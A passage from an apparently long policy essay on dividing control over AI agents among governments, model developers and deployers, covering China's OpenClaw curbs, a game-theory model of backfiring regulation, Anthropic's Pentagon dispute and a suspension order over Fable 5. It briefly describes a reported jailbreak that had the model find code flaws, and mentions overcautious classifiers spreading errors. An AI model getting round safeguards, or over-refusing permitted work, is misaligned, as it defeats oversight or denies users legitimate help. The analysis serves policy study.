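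Bloomberg relied on unnamed people for these details, and Reuters could not immediately verify them (Parashuraman, 2026, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*). Public guidance from the same weeks is consistent with them. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* describes guidelines from the industry ministry's vulnerability database and a warning from the central bank. Regulators also told businesses to restrict agents' access to sensitive data and audit their logs, according to the privacy association IAPP.

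Directing orders at deployers made sense here, because an order to one model developer would have left OpenClaw running on other companies' models. The Chinese government could also send its orders down an existing chain of command. It would have a harder time controlling millions of private users, and it didn't try to ban them from using OpenClaw.

### How a weak rule on one company can reduce safety

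Lawmakers might prefer to regulate only the company that builds the hiring agent, since it knows what the agent is for. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how this could make the product less safe. They model a game between a general developer, *G*, which makes the model, and a domain specialist, *D*, which adapts it. The game runs as follows:

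1. A regulator announces minimum safety levels, *θ*_G for the developer and *θ*_D for the specialist.
2. The companies bargain over revenue, and the developer gets a share *δ*.
3. The developer brings the technology to safety level *β*₀, or drops out.
4. The specialist raises the level to *β*₁, or drops out. If either drops out, both get nothing.

In the simplest version, their payoffs are:

*U*_G = *δrβ*₁ − *c*₀*β*₀²

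*U*_D = (1 − *δ*)*rβ*₁ − *c*₁(*β*₁ − *β*₀)²

Revenue rises with the final level of safety at a rate *r*. Each company pays for its own improvement, and the cost grows with the square of that improvement, so doubling the improvement quadruples the cost.

Suppose *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ are all 1 and the companies share revenue equally. With no regulation, each company raises safety by 0.25, because any further improvement would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's safety ends up at 0.50.

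Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.38, which the product already exceeds at 0.50. If the developer does nothing, the specialist will have to reach 0.38 alone, and the developer will earn half of that, or 0.19, and spend nothing. If the developer invests as before, it will earn 0.25 and spend 0.0625, leaving 0.1875. It therefore stops investing, the specialist does the minimum, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.38.

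| Minimum safety rule | Developer reaches | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Developer 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Developer 0.50, specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the game, some weak rule on the specialist backfires whenever each company gets a share of the revenue. A rule that requires at least the unregulated level of safety cannot backfire.

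Regulating both companies works best in this example, and both earn more than they would with no regulation. Promising each other to invest more wouldn't achieve the same result. Once the developer had raised safety to 0.50, the specialist would earn 0.313 by stopping at 0.75 and only 0.250 by continuing to 1.00, so it would break its promise. A law makes the promise credible, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may help explain why companies sometimes ask to be regulated.

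The model depends on two assumptions, that either company's safety work can replace the other's and that customers will pay more for a safer product. These seem about right for filtering out hostile instructions, which a developer can do in training or a builder can do in software. They fit approval steps less well. Anthropic cannot add an approval step to the software firm's program, however much it invests, and many customers would pay more for an agent without one. The model also depends on the regulator being able to measure safety and enforce its minimum.

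The AI Act places duties on model providers as well as on specialists. But a developer that excludes high-risk uses in its documents can avoid the duty to cooperate under Article 25 and leave more of the work to whoever builds the hiring agent, much as in the second row of the table.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

A developer's limit on autonomy has had one severe test, when Anthropic negotiated a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, an unusually powerful customer. Anthropic wanted to keep safeguards against only two uses of Claude, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports. The Pentagon rejected any limits from a private contractor, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, and wanted Claude for "all lawful purposes".

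In February 2026 President Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk (Fortune, 2026). Trump told federal agencies to stop doing business with the company. The designation also required other defence contractors to certify that they didn't use Anthropic's models in their government work, DW reported. Anthropic sued.

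In March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the designation, finding that it probably violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. On 27 August she ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism. She accepted that courts should defer to the government on national security, but found that the record showed retaliation and no evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its model, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*.

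Axios expected the government to appeal, and Anthropic was fighting a second designation, under another law, in a Washington appeals court. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* quotes Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, as saying after one of the rulings that the company was still a designated risk. He may have meant the second designation.

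Anthropic kept its limits, and the court protected it from punishment for defending them in public. But Lin's reasoning concerns retaliation, so it doesn't give developers the right to decide how an army uses AI or oblige the Pentagon to buy a model on Anthropic's terms. Anthropic could refuse to supply its model for a fully autonomous weapon, but it couldn't stop the government from building such a weapon with someone else's model.

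Few customers could retaliate on this scale. A bank that disliked a limit would change suppliers, and the bookshop owner would complain. The case therefore shows mainly that a developer can keep a narrow limit even when it loses a great deal by doing so. It is weaker evidence on whether a developer would risk a large contract over something as mundane as approval steps.

### The order to suspend Fable 5

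On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company disabled both models for everyone.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The company said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. This is Anthropic's account, and it had a product to defend. The government's evidence isn't public.

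Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the US government's use of export controls. Some American organisations later regained access to Mythos 5 with the government's approval, and by September Anthropic was selling Fable 5.1 to the public.

The order is good evidence that control at the developer's servers works quickly. After one letter, every agent that used the model lost access to it, including those whose owners Anthropic had never met. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* reports that Vercel also had to suspend Fable 5 for all users of its gateway.

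But Anthropic made none of the important decisions. It obeyed the order despite objecting to it. Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order had not met that standard. Giving developers control of agents therefore also puts that control within reach of the government where they are based, whether or not a legislature has agreed on any rules.

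### Power, collusion and ignorance

The Pentagon's complaint about a private contractor imposing limits is the familiar objection that nobody elected Anthropic. It has some force even for people who agree with Anthropic about weapons, because the company may next set a limit they dislike. Its executives answer to shareholders, and it can rewrite its usage policy without asking the people affected.

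Defenders of developer control reply that a seller may choose what to sell, and that customers who object can go elsewhere. This is a good answer while the limits are narrow and competitors' limits differ. But it is awkward for anyone who wants the limits to restrain agents generally, because customers who can easily leave can avoid them, and if customers can't leave, the developer is exercising something close to public power. Much of this difficulty would disappear if a legislature set the limits and left developers to enforce them, as Shevlane proposed for access to models.

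A common limit might stop customers from leaving, but it could also break competition law. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promised one another to refuse any agent without an approval step, a court could treat this as an agreement between competitors to restrict what they sell. Good intentions might not make it lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to bid against each other on price, and the Supreme Court rejected their argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

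Each developer can lawfully adopt a similar rule independently, and companies can ask a government to impose one on all of them. A statute would be safer, since the companies would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement with each other. It should also apply to the developers' own agents. Otherwise, developers could use a safety rule to make Cursor or OpenClaw less useful than Codex or Claude Code.

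Developers also know too little about most of the places where agents work. Schnurr gives the example of a personnel department that uses a vendor's settings to adjust how a hiring system scores applicants and to lower the cut-off for its shortlist. The risks may change even though nobody has changed the code. Anthropic, two steps further away, would see only CVs and rankings. To judge whether a person should review every rejection or only a sample, it would need to know how many people apply and what happens to those the agent rejects.

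A developer can forbid malware everywhere without local knowledge, but this is less true of autonomy, because an hour of unattended operation can be harmless in one business and reckless in another. Developers do know more about how their models fail. A bookshop chain, for example, has no way to discover for itself that a model tends to misread foreign qualifications. This makes Article 25's duty to disclose known failures sensible, and its exemption for developers that disclaim high-risk uses hard to justify.

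Dependence on a few developers also worries people for practical reasons. A business whose agents all ran on Fable 5 lost them on a Friday evening, though a well-prepared customer could have switched within minutes to Anthropic's other models, which stayed available. Concentration lets a developer fix a dangerous fault everywhere at once, but a mistaken rule or an overcautious classifier spreads just as fast. Businesses can protect themselves by keeping a substitute ready, but that weakens any limit the first developer sets.

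### Outer limits, with choices inside them

Most of these objections apply to a developer that chooses the right level of autonomy for every customer. They are weaker when developers set a few outer limits and deployers choose within them. Parts of this arrangement already exist. Anthropic's rule for dangerous machinery, for example, requires a way to stop the machinery but not approval of each movement. Article 14 works similarly for high-risk systems, except that a legislature sets the outer limits and the system's provider designs the oversight measures.

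For the hiring agent, the division might look like this:

- The law says which decisions need human oversight and who pays if there is none.
- Anthropic forbids a short list of uses, tells the software firm how Claude tends to fail at ranking people, and acts on abuse that it can see in the requests.
- The software firm builds the approval step, the logs and the stop button, and ships the agent with approval switched on.
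- The bookshop chain decides whether a person checks every rejection or only doubtful ones, gives someone the time to do it, and withholds any password the agent doesn't need.

Each party gets the decisions it can carry out. Anthropic cannot verify an approval, so its outer limits should mostly concern things it can see in a request, or features of agents it runs itself. The software firm can make the approval step work. Only the chain knows how many applications the person clicking "approve" has to read.

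Dividing the duties also creates gaps, because each party can assume that another is handling the problem. In Laufer and colleagues' game, a developer does this when only the specialist faces a rule. The remedy in their model is to give both companies duties strict enough to change what they do. In practice, it would also help to name one party that must compensate a rejected applicant first and can then recover the money from the others, so that the applicant doesn't have to work out whose software failed.

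The arrangement is weakest where a deployer wants to exceed the outer limit and has the means to do so. The Pentagon could look for another supplier. A company with its own hardware could move its hiring agent to downloaded weights, though it would have the same duties under the Act and a regulator could still inspect its logs. A regulator would have no logs to inspect if somebody ran an agent in secret.
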